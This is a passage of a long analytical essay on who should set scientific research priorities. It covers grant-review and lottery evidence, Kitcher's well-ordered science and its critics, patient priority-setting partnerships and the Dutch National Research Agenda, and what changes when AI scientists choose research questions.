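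If the conference had accepted 10% more papers, choosing the rejected papers with the highest average scores would have added work that ranked 7.75 percentile points higher in citations than choosing those with one unusually keen supporter. Choosing by keen supporter did no better than a lottery, to within five points. Conference papers differ from grant proposals, and Wang could trace citations for only about 70% of the rejected papers. Still, this is decent evidence that a panel's average score contains real information, even about work the panel rejected.

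Panels may be worst at judging the most original ideas. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports on a real grant competition at an American medical school, in which 142 researchers each scored 15 randomly assigned proposals out of 150, with everyone's identity hidden. A little novelty raised a proposal's score, but a lot lowered it. Boudreau and colleagues think reviewers misjudge ideas from outside the established way of thinking, though they can't rule out that very novel proposals are worse on average. A review of the wider evidence, *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?*, calls peer review "probably anti-innovation".

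The researchers scoring the proposals were also harsher on those close to their own expertise, perhaps because they could see more of the flaws. This is consistent with Weinberg's expectation that specialists would favor their own field, because a specialist can be hard on a rival's proposal and still think the whole field deserves more money. Boudreau and colleagues asked people to score single proposals for a fixed pot of money, while Weinberg was worried about panels asking for a bigger pot.

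### Drawing lots

If experts can discard bad proposals but can't reliably rank the good ones, a funder can use a partial lottery, which chooses among the good ones at random. The case for it is strongest near the funding cutoff. Wang describes an Australian analysis that simulated different draws of reviewers for 2,705 applications. Of the 620 that had won funding, 59% would have lost it in some simulations, and only 9% of all applications won every time.

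Some funders, including the Volkswagen Foundation in Germany and the Health Research Council of New Zealand, have used lotteries to choose among applications that meet a quality threshold, according to *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025). The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, began a trial in 2022 with grants of up to £10,000. Its fellows check each application for quality, and a random draw picks the winners from the about 60% that pass.

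The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports the first three years' results. Applications rose from about 600 a round to more than 1,100. The share from researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 13% to 19%, and their share of awards rose from 11% to 17%. Since their share of awards stayed two points below their share of applications, the change seems to come mostly from who applied rather than from the draw. The figures compare the years before and after the switch, so other changes may have contributed.

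The academy's chief executive told Times Higher Education that rejected applicants also seem to accept the result more readily (*Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars*, 2025). But the scheme's popularity has made winning harder. The 2025 round had 1,200 applications and 212 awards (British Academy, 2025). The academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because it can't yet tell how the research has turned out. A German funder held its lottery before peer review instead of after. A study listed in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) links this to greater representation of women and lower estimated costs.

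A lottery can fund a weaker proposal while rejecting one that is clearly better. Wang's results suggest that this is a real drawback, because average scores did better than a lottery even among rejected papers. But Wang's hypothetical lottery included every rejected paper, while funders usually draw only from proposals that have passed review. A sensible design would fund the clearly strongest proposals outright and use a lottery only for middle-ranked proposals whose relative merit is uncertain.

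Lotteries reduce the influence of reviewers' tastes within a funding program, but someone still decides whether to create the program, such as a fund for the humanities, and how large it should be.

### Expertise and values

The main objection to leaving the agenda to scientists is that knowing the facts gives them no special authority over values. A biologist may know that a malaria vaccine is ten years away and a cure for baldness only three, but training in biology doesn't teach anyone how long a delay in one is worth accepting to get the other. One response is Philip Kitcher's ideal of well-ordered science, in which research answers the questions that informed representatives of everyone would choose.

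One reply is that facts and values are hard to separate in practice. People can't decide how much they want an answer until someone explains what it might lead to, and Polanyi thinks outsiders can't take part in the community where discoveries are made. These are good reasons to include scientists in setting the agenda, but they don't justify excluding everyone else.

Polanyi's better-known reply is that nobody can steer research toward useful ends, because nobody can foresee its uses. In January 1945, someone on a BBC radio program asked him and Bertrand Russell about the technical uses of relativity, and neither could think of any. Seven months later the first atomic bombs exploded, releasing energy in line with Einstein's equation. Einstein could hardly have planned for this 40 years earlier, and many other discoveries had to be made before the bomb was possible.

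Polanyi's story supports his argument less than it seems to. While he and Russell were failing to think of a use for relativity, thousands of people in a secret government program were working on one. The original discovery was unplanned, but by 1945 the government was planning its application on an enormous scale. Uses become easier to foresee as research gets closer to them, so his argument is stronger for theoretical physics than for a search for new battery materials. Weinberg, who knew of examples such as the laser, thought unforeseen uses were the exception.

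If the uses of research are unforeseeable, scientists can't foresee them either, so unpredictability doesn't give them a better claim than anyone else to choose what gets studied. It does support having many funders, many approaches and some money for work with no obvious purpose. A legislature could reasonably give scientists a budget and let them choose freely within it, as it gives judges independence. Polanyi himself believed that voters would support science for its own sake, and that universities should have the courage to ask them. Scientists who persuade voters get their right to choose from the voters' agreement.

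### Copies of the same scientist

Mutual adjustment might suit AI scientists well, because they could read each new result within minutes, including the failed experiments that people rarely publish, and change their plans at once. The Cosmos Institute's *AI and the Republic of Science* asks whether such systems would be participants that use their own judgment and can change the scientific community's norms, or remain tools that serve whoever directs them.

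But Polanyi's argument depends on independent initiatives, and a thousand copies of one model may not provide them. Human scientists differ in training, skill and stubbornness. A problem that is just hard enough for one is boring or hopeless for another, so they spread out across different problems. Copies of a model have the same abilities and learned from the same data, so they will probably all respond to a new result with much the same next step. If they work separately, they're like Polanyi's jigsaw helpers with duplicate sets, who do hardly better than one person.

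Copies that share their results could divide up the work and do far better than that. But someone has to write the rule for dividing it, and whoever does is acting as a central planner. In Polanyi's version nobody needs such a rule, because the helpers are already looking at different parts of the puzzle.

Fujimura's final runs, which kept returning to the same satellite data, give a hint of the problem, though the procedure was partly responsible.

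Shared blind spots would also weaken the checking that Polanyi relies on. Suppose three reviewers each have a 30% chance of missing a serious flaw. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is about 3%. If they always miss the same flaws, the chance is still 30%, and adding a hundred copies of the same model won't reduce it. Agreement between a chemist and a biologist is informative partly because they tend to make different mistakes. Copies of one model could easily agree more often than human reviewers do, and a funder might mistake this agreement for accuracy.

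A company that retrains its model can change the judgment of every copy at once, which no ministry could do to a country's scientists. Research could look decentralized because AI scientists worked in hundreds of laboratories, while one developer's decisions shaped what all of them found interesting. That developer would have the central authority Polanyi feared, even if it never meant to set anyone's agenda.

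Some of this independence can be restored. Laboratories could give their AI scientists different data, tools and instructions. Funders could insist on models from several developers, which would probably help, though it may add less independence than expected because developers train their models on many of the same papers. A partial lottery might be more useful here than it is among people. If every copy ranks the same 50 hypotheses in the same order, drawing some of them at random will at least spread the experiments out.

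## Should science follow what an informed public would choose?

Lotteries and a mix of models can spread experiments over more questions, but they can't determine which subjects deserve experiments. Philip Kitcher, a philosopher at Columbia University, proposed an ideal he calls well-ordered science, in which research follows what informed representatives of the public would choose if they took one another's needs seriously. He introduced it in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001) and revised it in *Science in a Democratic Society* (2011).

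### Why significance depends on people

Science looks for significant truths rather than truths in general. Counting the commas in yesterday's newspapers would establish a truth, but nobody should fund it. Kitcher once assumed that some truths are significant in themselves, but by 2001 he had come to think that a question is significant only in relation to what a community needs or is curious about.

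*Regarding scientific significance* (Magnus, 2008) explains why it is hard to define significance without mentioning people. Helping scientists discover further truths isn't enough to make a truth significant, because the further truths might be trivia. They would have to be significant too, so we would still need to define significance. The number of truths an inquiry could produce doesn't determine its significance either, because most inquiries could produce infinitely many.

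A question can also lose its significance while its answer stays the same. Before anyone had found the bacterium that causes syphilis, researchers studied how cases varied with climate and season, hoping for a clue to the cause. Once they found the bacterium, the question no longer mattered much. Kitcher draws such dependencies as "significance graphs", in which arrows run from important questions to the smaller ones that help answer them. He thinks the arrows ultimately start either from practical goals, such as health, or from natural curiosity, such as a child's curiosity about a Tyrannosaurus skeleton.

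If significance depends on interests, somebody has to decide whose interests count. Kitcher (2013), in *Toward a Pragmatist Philosophy of Science*, points out that the Royal Society of the 1660s admitted only "gentlemen free and unconfin'd", who could study whatever they liked because little depended on their choice. Today's scientists affect the health and wealth of whole countries. He thinks their claim to choose their own questions is left over from that earlier time.

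### A year of instrument time

The 2001 book describes an imaginary procedure, which Jamieson (2002) summarizes in *Science's Social Responsibility*. The deliberators start with their existing preferences and revise them after learning about the research and about one another. They then agree on the issues they want science to address and how much each matters. Impartial experts estimate the chances of success, and a disinterested arbitrator uses these priorities and estimates to draw up several possible agendas. Finally, the deliberators vote on which agenda best reflects the community's wishes.

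Suppose an AI laboratory has a year of instrument time to allocate, and three research programs are competing for it. One would look for a snakebite drug that farm workers could carry in a pocket, another would look for a cheaper battery to store solar power, and the third would study how the first self-copying molecules formed. The software will pick the individual experiments, so the deliberators only have to divide the year among the programs.

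A hundred people represent everyone with an interest in the choice. On a show of hands at the start, 60 want the battery, 30 the origin of life and 10 the snakebite drug. Then the tutors explain that dozens of companies are already working on similar batteries, and that the existing antivenom has to stay in a hospital refrigerator. Farm workers describe what happens to people who are three hours from the hospital. They in turn learn why anyone cares about molecules from four billion years ago. After all this, the group divides 100 points among the three goals, and the experts add their estimates:

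| Program | Points | Chance of success with half the year | Chance of success with the whole year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Snakebite drug | 50 | 20% | 30% |
| Battery | 30 | 15% | 25% |
| Origin of life | 20 | 15% | 20% |

The arbitrator could multiply each project's points by its chance of success and add the results. Spending the whole year on the drug gives 0.30 × 50 = 15 points. Splitting it between the drug and the battery gives 0.20 × 50 + 0.15 × 30 = 14.5, and splitting it between the drug and the origin of life gives 13. Spending the whole year on the battery, which most people wanted at first, gives 7.5.

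The deliberators don't have to choose the agenda with the highest score. They might prefer to split the year between the drug and the battery, since 14.5 is hardly worse than 15 and fewer people would get nothing. Suppose 58 of them vote for the split over spending the whole year on the drug. (With three or more agendas on the ballot, the winner can depend on the voting rule.) The laboratory's research is then well-ordered if it splits the year this way. Kitcher doesn't require anyone to hold the meeting, so a director who chose the same split on her own would also meet the standard.

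### From a vote to a conversation

In Kitcher's 2011 book, the imaginary procedure becomes an "ideal conversation" whose participants represent every human point of view, including those of people not yet born. In the 2001 version, the participants were all citizens of one society. Kitcher asks why anyone should divide the world by country for this purpose rather than by, say, the size of people's tax bills. He also doubts that anyone could defend ignoring the needs of poor countries to an audience that included their representatives.

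The participants also have to be better people, each of whom understands a wide range of research and tries to advance the wishes that the others eventually form. They look for a combination of projects that best serves everyone's life plans without neglecting anyone's interests. Majority voting still has a role in setting the agenda.

Brown, in a review of *Science in a Democratic Society*, identifies a less obvious change in Kitcher's view. In Kitcher's 2001 account, scientists could work out which questions were significant, based on practical uses and natural curiosity, and bring the results to the deliberators before moral and political values came in. In his 2011 account, the deliberators' conversation determines which problems are significant. Kitcher also extends that conversation beyond the research agenda to matters such as how much evidence scientists should require before they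 accept a claim.

### Between the experts and the crowd

Kitcher calls a system "vulgar democracy" if its research follows whatever citizens want, however little they know. He thinks scientists are right to fear it. In the example, the whole year would have gone to the battery under vulgar democracy, partly because people didn't know how many companies were already making one.

Kitcher rejects rule by experts because scientists understandably pursue the questions that fascinate them, while the governments that pay them respond to powerful groups. People who are neither scientists nor members of powerful groups can go unheard. The chemists who run the laboratory might well have devoted the year to the origin of life. According to Brown, Kitcher also holds that nobody is an expert on value judgments.

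Jamieson calls this a "Goldilocks strategy" because Kitcher rejects two extremes and offers something in the middle. Few people defend either extreme, and many plausible arrangements lie between them, such as Weinberg's panels that include outsiders, or a legislature that sets budgets and lets scientists choose the projects. Showing that both extremes are bad doesn't show that an imaginary conversation is the best alternative.

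Scientists may also worry that ordinary people would vote against basic research. Kitcher replies that the tutors would teach them some history. For example, Thomas Hunt Morgan studied heredity in fruit flies instead of tackling human genetics directly, and his work eventually led to the molecular biology behind much of modern medicine. Deliberators who knew this could fund research with no immediate use. They could also fund a purely theoretical question if it interested enough people, though Kitcher thinks they should weigh that interest against more ordinary needs.

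Polanyi objected that nobody can foresee the uses of research. Kitcher agrees that nature is unpredictable, but notes that families also plan for uncertain futures and revise their plans. This is a reasonable reply for a laboratory deciding how to divide up a single year's work. It's weaker for research whose uses may be 40 years away, because the experts would have little basis for their estimates and the deliberators would rely on rough analogies with fruit fly research.

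### Why should an imaginary vote count?

Keren (2013), in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science*, agrees with Kitcher that science needs some standard for judging its agenda. But Keren thinks that neither the usual arguments for democracy nor Kitcher's own reasons support using what an informed public would choose as that standard.

In 2001, Kitcher relied on the fact that modern societies already accept democratic ideals. Keren replies that people can value democracy without wanting it to settle everything, so we need to ask why democracy is valuable. Some philosophers say that taking part in public decisions improves people's character, but people don't get this benefit from a discussion that is only imagined. Others say that voters tend to choose better policies than rulers do. An imaginary electorate of perfectly informed people might choose even better ones, but that helps only if someone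 can predict its choices. Keren adds that if people could get the benefits of democracy just by imagining votes, there would be a powerful argument for doing without real ones.

Equality looks like a more promising basis, since much of Kitcher's complaint is that science neglects the poor. But treating people as equals doesn't mean giving them an equal say in everything. If people have a right to their own property, they can spend it on research that no majority would choose. When two questions differ only in intellectual interest, the choice probably matters most to the scientists who will spend their lives on one of them. A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, might therefore give those scientists more say.

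In 2011, Kitcher argued more ambitiously that no one is an expert on ethical questions in general, and that the right answers are those all of humanity would reach in an ideal conversation. Keren thinks that even if this is correct, such a conversation might endorse utilitarianism, which might then leave part of the research agenda to scientists.

A defender of Kitcher could answer that the deliberators are free to delegate. The hundred people in the example might give the chemists ten weeks to use as they please, and a laboratory that did the same would still be well-ordered. The ideal would then allow a good deal of scientific freedom. But Keren's main question remains. People who lose a real vote have at least had a chance to take part, and it is harder to explain why a research team should give up its instrument time because of a hypothetical vote.

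### Could anyone know the result?

In her review of Kitcher's 2001 book, the philosopher Helen Longino asked how privately funded research could come under the ideal. Kitcher (2002), in *Reply to Helen Longino*, found the question "somewhat peculiar". He wrote that anyone who accepts the ideal should resist the privatization of research, because companies respond to the uninformed preferences of the rich and powerful. This answer is consistent, but it doesn't help anyone decide what a private laboratory should do next. Longino's question is more pressing now than in 2002 because companies own some of the leading AI scientists.

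Kitcher also clarified in the reply that well-ordered science is an ideal to aim at, and said he lacked the empirical knowledge needed to work out how to approach it. The common complaint that nobody could hold the conversation therefore misreads his proposal.

Larroulet Philippi (2019) argues in *Well-Ordered Science's Basic Problem* that this defense fails because nobody can know what the ideal is. Larroulet Philippi distinguishes ideals that consist of a procedure from ideals that consist of an answer. A fair election is a procedure, and people have to hold one to find out who should govern. The political philosopher John Rawls offered an answer. He asked which principles of justice people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society, and anyone who accepts his principles can apply them without repeating the thought experiment. Kitcher's ideal is also an answer, the list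 of projects that the deliberators would choose, but he never supplies the list.

Rawls set himself a much easier problem than Kitcher did. His imaginary people all want the same basic goods, know nothing about their own circumstances and choose from a short list of principles. Philosophers still disagree about whether he correctly worked out what they would choose. Kitcher's deliberators bring every perspective in the world, and have to decide which projects to support in every science and how much support each should get.

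The laboratory example has the same weakness, because its numbers are invented. If the group had moved five points from the snakebite drug to the battery, their order would have reversed, with the split scoring 14.25 and the drug alone 13.5. No real director could tell which set of points a hundred perfectly informed and considerate people would choose.

Kitcher does claim that the deliberators would endorse his "fair-share principle", under which each disease should receive research in proportion to the suffering it causes, leaving aside how tractable the problems are. By that measure, he says, many diseases of poor countries get about a hundredth of the research they should. But Larroulet Philippi argues that the deliberators could just as plausibly give extra weight to the people who are worst off, or put equal effort into each disease even if some are harder to treat. The principle also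 can't be used to choose between medicine and cosmology.

The fair-share principle can produce odd results even within medicine. In *On the unfairness of the "fair-share principle" for health research*, the philosopher Victoria Wang (2025) compares diseases using a standard measure, the years of life lost to early death plus the years lived with disability. In 2019, back and neck pain accounted for 3.37% of the global total, and malaria and tuberculosis together for 3.8%. If the problems were equally tractable, the principle would give the two pairs nearly equal funding, although the average malaria patient loses far more than someone with back pain.

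Larroulet Philippi doubts that a real group of citizens could reveal what the ideal one would decide, because no real group represents every interest in the world, understands all the relevant research and devotes itself to everyone else's wishes. An AI that predicted what people would value after reflection would face a similar difficulty, because nobody has the ideal group's answers to check its predictions against.

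The objection seems right about complete agendas, but some individual cases are easy. If the laboratory spent its year on a better dye for the owner's show dogs, the deliberators would clearly disapprove. But people can already see what is wrong with such cases without asking what deliberators would choose. In a passage quoted by Larroulet Philippi, Reiss and Kitcher's *Biomedical Research, Neglected Diseases, and Well-Ordered Science* (2009) defends the fair-share principle whether or not readers accept the ideal. Keren similarly thinks the neglect of poor people's diseases would fail any plausible test of equality. Kitcher's strongest criticism of science, that it neglects these diseases, may therefore not depend on his theory.

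### The values of actual people

In *Well-Ordered Science and Public Trust in Science*, Irzık and Kurtulmus accept much of this criticism but think Kitcher's work can help explain when people should trust scientists. Evidence is never complete, so scientists can accept a false claim or reject a true one. How much evidence they should require depends partly on which mistake would be worse, which is a value judgment. Irzık and Kurtulmus argue that when public welfare is at stake, scientists should weigh the two mistakes as the actual public would.

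Irzık and Kurtulmus compare trusting scientists to taking financial advice. A client might sensibly invest only some of their money with a competent adviser who enjoys risk more than they do, but all of it with an equally competent adviser who shares their caution. Irzık and Kurtulmus call trust in the first adviser "basic" and trust in the second "enhanced". For scientists to earn enhanced trust, they must share the public's values, and people must have good reason to believe that they do. A scientific community drawn from all parts of society would help, because people can see who the scientists are more easily than they can judge their methods.

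This argument is about standards of evidence, and it doesn't automatically apply to the research agenda. A farm worker could trust the laboratory's battery paper and still think the laboratory should have studied snakebites. But a similar argument supports using real people's values to set the agenda, because people have little reason to support a laboratory whose priorities they don't share, even if imaginary deliberators would approve of those priorities. The public doesn't have a single set of values, though. In the British controversy over the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, scientists probably thought mainly about public health, while parents thought about their own children.

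Irzık and Kurtulmus would also change how the public gets its information. They think Kitcher's tutoring runs only from experts to the public and "smacks of indoctrination". Sometimes experts need to learn from the public. For example, chemists might design an excellent snakebite drug but put it in a glass vial that any farm worker could have told them would break.

### What the ideal can still do

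Keren suggests using the imaginary conversation as a warning sign. If informed people who care about each other seem unlikely to approve an agenda, that is a reason to look again at whose interests it leaves out. Magnus reaches a similar view about basic research, where the ideal may draw attention to what makes one arrangement better than another, though it doesn't yield a precise agenda. This use is modest but worthwhile, because a director dividing up a year of instrument time could easily forget about people she has never met.

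To guide agenda-setting, the theory needs a change that Kitcher resisted. In 2001 he wrote that trying to copy the ideal procedure across a whole population would probably be "an extraordinarily bad idea". By 2013 he was recommending something smaller: a survey of what science has achieved and where it looks promising, a review of human needs that includes poor countries, and a representative group of people who learn about both and try to balance the available resources. Citizens have taken part in exercises of this kind.

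Nobody can check whether such a group chooses what the ideal deliberators would have chosen, so its authority has to come from something else, most plausibly that real people with a stake in the outcome had a fair chance to learn, argue and decide. Brown thinks the philosopher John Dewey, whom Kitcher follows in much of the 2011 book, would have preferred this actual participation even if its results departed from the ideal. Kitcher, however, seems content for an elite to decide if it gets close to the right answer.

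Philip Kitcher's 2011 book, *Science in a Democratic Society*, proposes citizen juries, but mainly so that their members can learn about science and report back to everyone else. Richardson, in a review of the book, thinks that isn't enough for democratic decisions about what society should aim for. Representative bodies would need the power to decide important public matters. In the laboratory's case, the hundred people would need the power to decide how the year is used.

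## What happens when citizens and patients do set priorities?

Citizens and patients have helped to set research priorities hundreds of times, but usually as advisers. Somebody else has nearly always controlled the money.

### Ten questions for each disease

The James Lind Alliance, a British non-profit, runs partnerships in which patients, carers and clinicians agree on ten research priorities, usually for a single condition. It has supported more than 200 partnerships, according to *Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities across the UK and Ireland*. Drug companies can't take part, and researchers who don't treat patients can't vote. The Alliance reasons that both groups have other ways to influence research.

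*Research priorities for children's cancer* (Aldiss, Hollis and colleagues, 2023) describes one partnership that opened an online survey in September 2020, to which 488 survivors, relatives and professionals sent 1,299 questions. The team removed the irrelevant ones, merged those that overlapped and searched the literature for existing answers, which left 101. In a second survey, 327 people each chose up to 15 of these. For the shortlist, the organizers took the top ten questions from each of three groups: patients and survivors, relatives and friends, and professionals. This gave the 27 patients and survivors as much influence as the 210 relatives and friends.

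Children and young people had a separate process, in which 71 answered surveys written for different ages. Eight then came to a workshop, where they voted with stickers on questions about subjects such as school, being in hospital, and family and pets. Their top five went to a final workshop in November 2022, where 25 young adults, carers and professionals agreed on the ten priorities. The top priority was to find treatments that are both effective and kinder.

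By then more than two years had passed since the first survey opened. A typical partnership takes 12 to 18 months. The alliance's guidebook allows about 10 days' work for an independent adviser, 20 to 30 days for someone to sort the questions and check the evidence, and at least a day or two a week for a coordinator. Each partnership must find its own funding, and the cost depends largely on how much of this time its members can donate.

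Some partnerships have led to new studies. *Patients’, clinicians’ and the research communities’ priorities for treatment research* (Crowe, Fenton and colleagues, 2015) reports that a partnership on asthma found strong support for research on breathing exercises, and a randomized trial followed. A partnership on hearing loss has counted nine funded projects on its priorities. The National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), Britain's main public funder of clinical research, now has a rolling call for studies that address the partnerships' priorities (Edinburgh Neuroscience, *NIHR James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships (rolling call)*).

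### Questions from the Dutch public

In April 2015, the organizers of the Dutch National Research Agenda invited everyone in the Netherlands to send in a question for scientists, and a popular television talk show encouraged its viewers to take part. Individuals sent in 7,080 questions and organizations 4,620, for a total of 11,700, according to the Steering Committee's *From Vision for Science to Dutch National Research Agenda in 365 days*.

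Five juries appointed by the national academy of sciences and its academy for younger researchers were supposed to assess every question, but there were too many, so software grouped similar questions and the juries reorganized these into 248 broader groups. The juries wanted challenging questions that researchers could investigate within ten years, preferably in fields where the Netherlands already had strong research groups. After three conferences with 900 participants in total, the juries and a writing group cut the list to 140. The committee presented the agenda in November 2015, a year after ministers had asked for it.

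The ministers had expected a few priority themes. The committee decided that a short list wouldn't do justice to the questions, so it linked related ones in 16 "routes". Nearly every part of the Dutch research system had feared losing money to the agenda, which probably made it hard to leave anything out. Technopolis Group, a consultancy, says the organizers clustered the questions without making any choices.

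By the end of 2021, €200 million had gone to 190 projects, but Technopolis Group found that most of the questions had no project. Cursor's *Dutch Research Agenda distributes €93 million* reports on one round of grants, in which 21 consortia received money for problems such as protecting the coast from climate change and keeping antibiotics effective. After an evaluation in 2022, NWO, the Dutch research council, limited its 2024 call to fixed themes, making some of the selection that ministers had wanted in 2014.

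### A dialogue about nanotechnology

Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council held a smaller exercise in 2008, while preparing to fund research on nanotechnology for healthcare. Groups of citizens in four cities met twice to learn about possible uses of very small particles and devices and discuss them with scientists. They tended to favor preventing illness and detecting it early, and they liked technology that would give people more control over their own health. They were more wary of devices that would diagnose and treat people automatically. The council used these views, along with advice from scientists and clinicians, to shape its call for proposals.

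These citizens were advising a council that had money and was about to spend it, which neither the Dutch public nor most patient partnerships could count on. But the council had already chosen nanotechnology, and the workshops weren't designed to find out whether the money would do more good in another field.

### Do researchers study what patients want?

The James Lind Alliance was partly a response to a 2000 study of knee osteoarthritis. Tallon and colleagues found that the vast majority of published treatment studies tested drugs, while patients and clinicians wanted better evidence on physiotherapy, surgery and ways of coping with the condition.

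Crowe and colleagues made a similar comparison across many conditions. They classified the 126 treatments mentioned in the priorities of 14 partnerships, and did the same for random samples of trials that recruited patients in Britain between 2003 and 2012. The table uses the corrected figures they published later in 2015.

| Type of treatment | Priorities of patients and clinicians | Non-commercial trials | Commercial trials |
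| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drugs and vaccines | 18% | 37% | 86% |
| Surgery, radiotherapy, devices and diagnostics | 23% | 31% | 11% |
| Other, such as exercise, education and psychological therapy | 59% | 32% | 3% |

Companies mostly test drugs, as expected, but drugs were also twice as common in non-commercial trials as in the priorities. Crowe and colleagues suggest that researchers may never think of some of the patients' questions, and that drug trials are usually easier to design than trials of psychological therapy. The true gap may be somewhat smaller, because a registry of mostly clinical trials will miss other kinds of research that suit some of these priorities better.

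Later studies also found gaps. *Assessing the extent to which current clinical research is consistent with patient priorities* found that only about 20% of clinical research addressed the ten priorities of people on or nearing dialysis. But in *Cutting the research pie*, a study of psychosocial research on blood cancers, patients, carers and health professionals divided an imaginary budget in broadly similar ways, so the disagreement isn't necessarily between patients and the people who treat them.

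In *Does Current United Kingdom Childhood Cancer Research Address the James Lind Alliance Priorities?*, Bish, Gibson and colleagues (2026) matched 452 British studies, worth £113 million, to the 23 questions discussed at the children's cancer partnership's final workshop. Five of the questions had no funding. One of these, how to make hospital a better experience, with better food, internet, toys and visiting, was the children's own first choice.

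The evidence that the funders ignored the list is weaker than it sounds, because the study covers grants made from January 2020 and the partnership didn't agree on its priorities until November 2022. The top priority also did very well, with £94.2 million going to studies related to effective and kinder treatments. That may reflect the priority's breadth more than its influence, because 85% of those studies were pre-clinical, such as laboratory work on drug resistance, and all 452 studies matched at least one priority.

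A hospital could also improve its food without a research grant. It is harder to excuse having no studies on how young people move from children's to adult services, or on the long-term effects of the antibiotics and painkillers children take during treatment.

### Who turns up, and who writes the question

People who volunteer for these exercises are rarely typical. In the children's cancer partnership, only 10% of those who answered the first survey were patients or survivors, and men and people from ethnic minorities were underrepresented. In the Netherlands, critics suspected scientists of sending in questions about their own work to get it funded.

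Drawing participants by lot, as mini-publics usually do, would help with both problems. But Britain has only about 1,800 new cases of childhood cancer a year, so a random group of 100 adults would probably include nobody who had lived through it. The partnership instead gave patients' votes extra weight and ran separate surveys for children. That seems better than a lottery when the research concerns a single disease. For dividing money between diseases, a lottery seems better because people with a personal stake would all argue for their own disease.

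Organizers can also influence the result by how they phrase and group the questions. The James Lind Alliance limits this influence by starting with an open survey and putting patients and carers on the steering group. The risk returns after the workshop, when someone has to turn the ten priorities into precise research questions. The priorities are usually broad topics, as the Alliance's *Setting up a Priority Setting Partnership* explains.

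For *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships?* (2020), Staley, Crowe and colleagues interviewed 20 people who between them knew about 25 partnerships. They found that few partnerships had involved patients in turning priorities into research questions. One partnership wanted to know how parenting styles affect the treatment of young people with mental health problems. Funders took this to be about the effect of parents' mental illness on their children, which researchers had already studied a lot. In another case, the NIHR asked for a survey of how the health service manages incontinence in disabled children. Parents pointed out that this would miss what families do for themselves. The researchers included the families' own work in their application, which was successful, and two of the parents joined the study team.

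### Who listens

A list of priorities has little effect unless a funder adopts it. Staley and colleagues heard of no researcher who had changed plans because of such a list. Researchers mostly cited the priorities to strengthen the case for studies they already wanted to do. Seven years after a partnership on Lyme disease set its priorities, nobody in Britain had started research on any of them.

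Partnerships did better when a charity with its own research budget ran them, or when their members kept working with funders after the workshop. The same person led partnerships on eczema and cellulitis, a skin infection. An established patient society backed the eczema partnership, but no organization existed to keep promoting the cellulitis priorities.

A list that doctors drew up for themselves did much better. In 2015, a network of researchers in children's emergency medicine in Britain and Ireland asked its own members for priorities, without involving patients or families, and has since addressed most of the original list. The members could do the research they had voted for. This is only one case, but it suggests that patients' lists have little influence mainly because patients don't control the research.

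Large funders could at least report how much of their spending goes to patients' priorities. *Identifying Common Patient-Oriented Priorities for Child and Adolescent Health Research and Care* found that the big health funders in Britain, Canada and the United States don't appear to do so.

### What about basic research?

One person who had led a partnership told Staley and colleagues that some basic questions "were never going to be brought up" by patients, yet could be essential to medical progress. This is probably true, since a parent is unlikely to ask about a protein that nobody has yet connected with cancer.

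Patients' priorities have taken little funding away from basic research. None of the charities that Staley and colleagues interviewed funds only what is on its list, and three quarters of the British childhood cancer studies were pre-clinical. The scope of a survey also affects what people ask, because a survey about a disease will attract questions about that disease. When the Dutch organizers invited questions about anything, people asked whether the universe is a computer. In *Introduction*, de Graaf, Molenaar and Rinnooy Kan mention someone who wanted to know whether we could build a funicular to the moon, and argue that this kind of curiosity drives fundamental research.

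### Deciding in advance

An AI scientist may choose a research question in an hour, while a patient partnership takes a year or more to set priorities. If the AI had to wait for a new partnership before choosing each question, it would be idle nearly all the time, and its owners would soon stop consulting patients.

The discussion itself is hard to speed up. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, argue that people need time to understand each other and reconsider their views, and that compressing this process would destroy much of its value. But a panel can make the choices that depend on people's values before the AI starts work, so it doesn't have to discuss every experiment.

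Suppose a charity gives an AI scientist a year's budget for childhood cancer research. Before the year begins, a panel of survivors, parents and nurses could decide how much to spend on new treatments and how much on improving life after treatment. They could say whether they prefer a small improvement soon or a slim chance of a cure much later, and which experiments they wouldn't accept. They could also reserve some money for basic research that none of them would know how to request. The AI would then choose research questions within these limits. The panel would meet again at the end of the year, or sooner if a surprising result made the panel's instructions obsolete.

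The Young Academy, a Dutch organization of younger scientists, has tried a method that would suit such a panel. Participants in its *Research Funding Consultation* faced the same constraints as policymakers, proposed a solution within them and could explain their choices. An AI's operators would learn more from this than from a list of ten topics, because participants have to say what they would give up.

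The fixed shares would matter more for an AI than for human researchers, since AI scientists are likely to favor questions whose answers are easy to check. It takes months to find out whether children cope better in hospital when their siblings can visit, however capable the AI is. Without protected money for such studies, the gap that Crowe and colleagues found could widen.

The AI could also misread its instructions. When funders misunderstood the question about parenting styles, people from the partnership noticed while talking to them. An AI could make the same mistake in hundreds of studies before anyone looked. A few panel members could guard against this by checking a random sample of its questions every month, which might take an evening.

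### Letting AI run the discussion

AI could also save time in the panel's own work. In the children's cancer partnership, one researcher spent January to May 2022 searching for studies that might already have answered the questions. A language model could now do much of this search in a day or two.

Letting AI take part in the discussion is more controversial. An early example was the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers presented in 2024. It drafted a group statement from participants' opinions, then revised it using their criticisms. Participants often preferred its statements to those of human mediators. In 2025, the Washington, D.C., government used an online platform called Deliberation.io for public discussions.

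Enríquez and colleagues think language models could open up deliberation to many more people. Citizens' assemblies usually have 50 to 200 members, partly because trained facilitators, venues and payments to participants are expensive, while a language model could summarize thousands of contributions at little extra cost. They also warn that these summaries tend to omit minority views. This would be a serious problem for a research agenda, because only one family might have written in about a particular rare disease.

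Some people may not want to take part if AI helps run the discussion. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,850 Germans. Each person read about six tasks in running a public discussion, three done by people and three by AI, and rated their interest in joining. The average rating was 3.95. When AI did the task, interest was 0.30 points lower and respondents expected a worse discussion.

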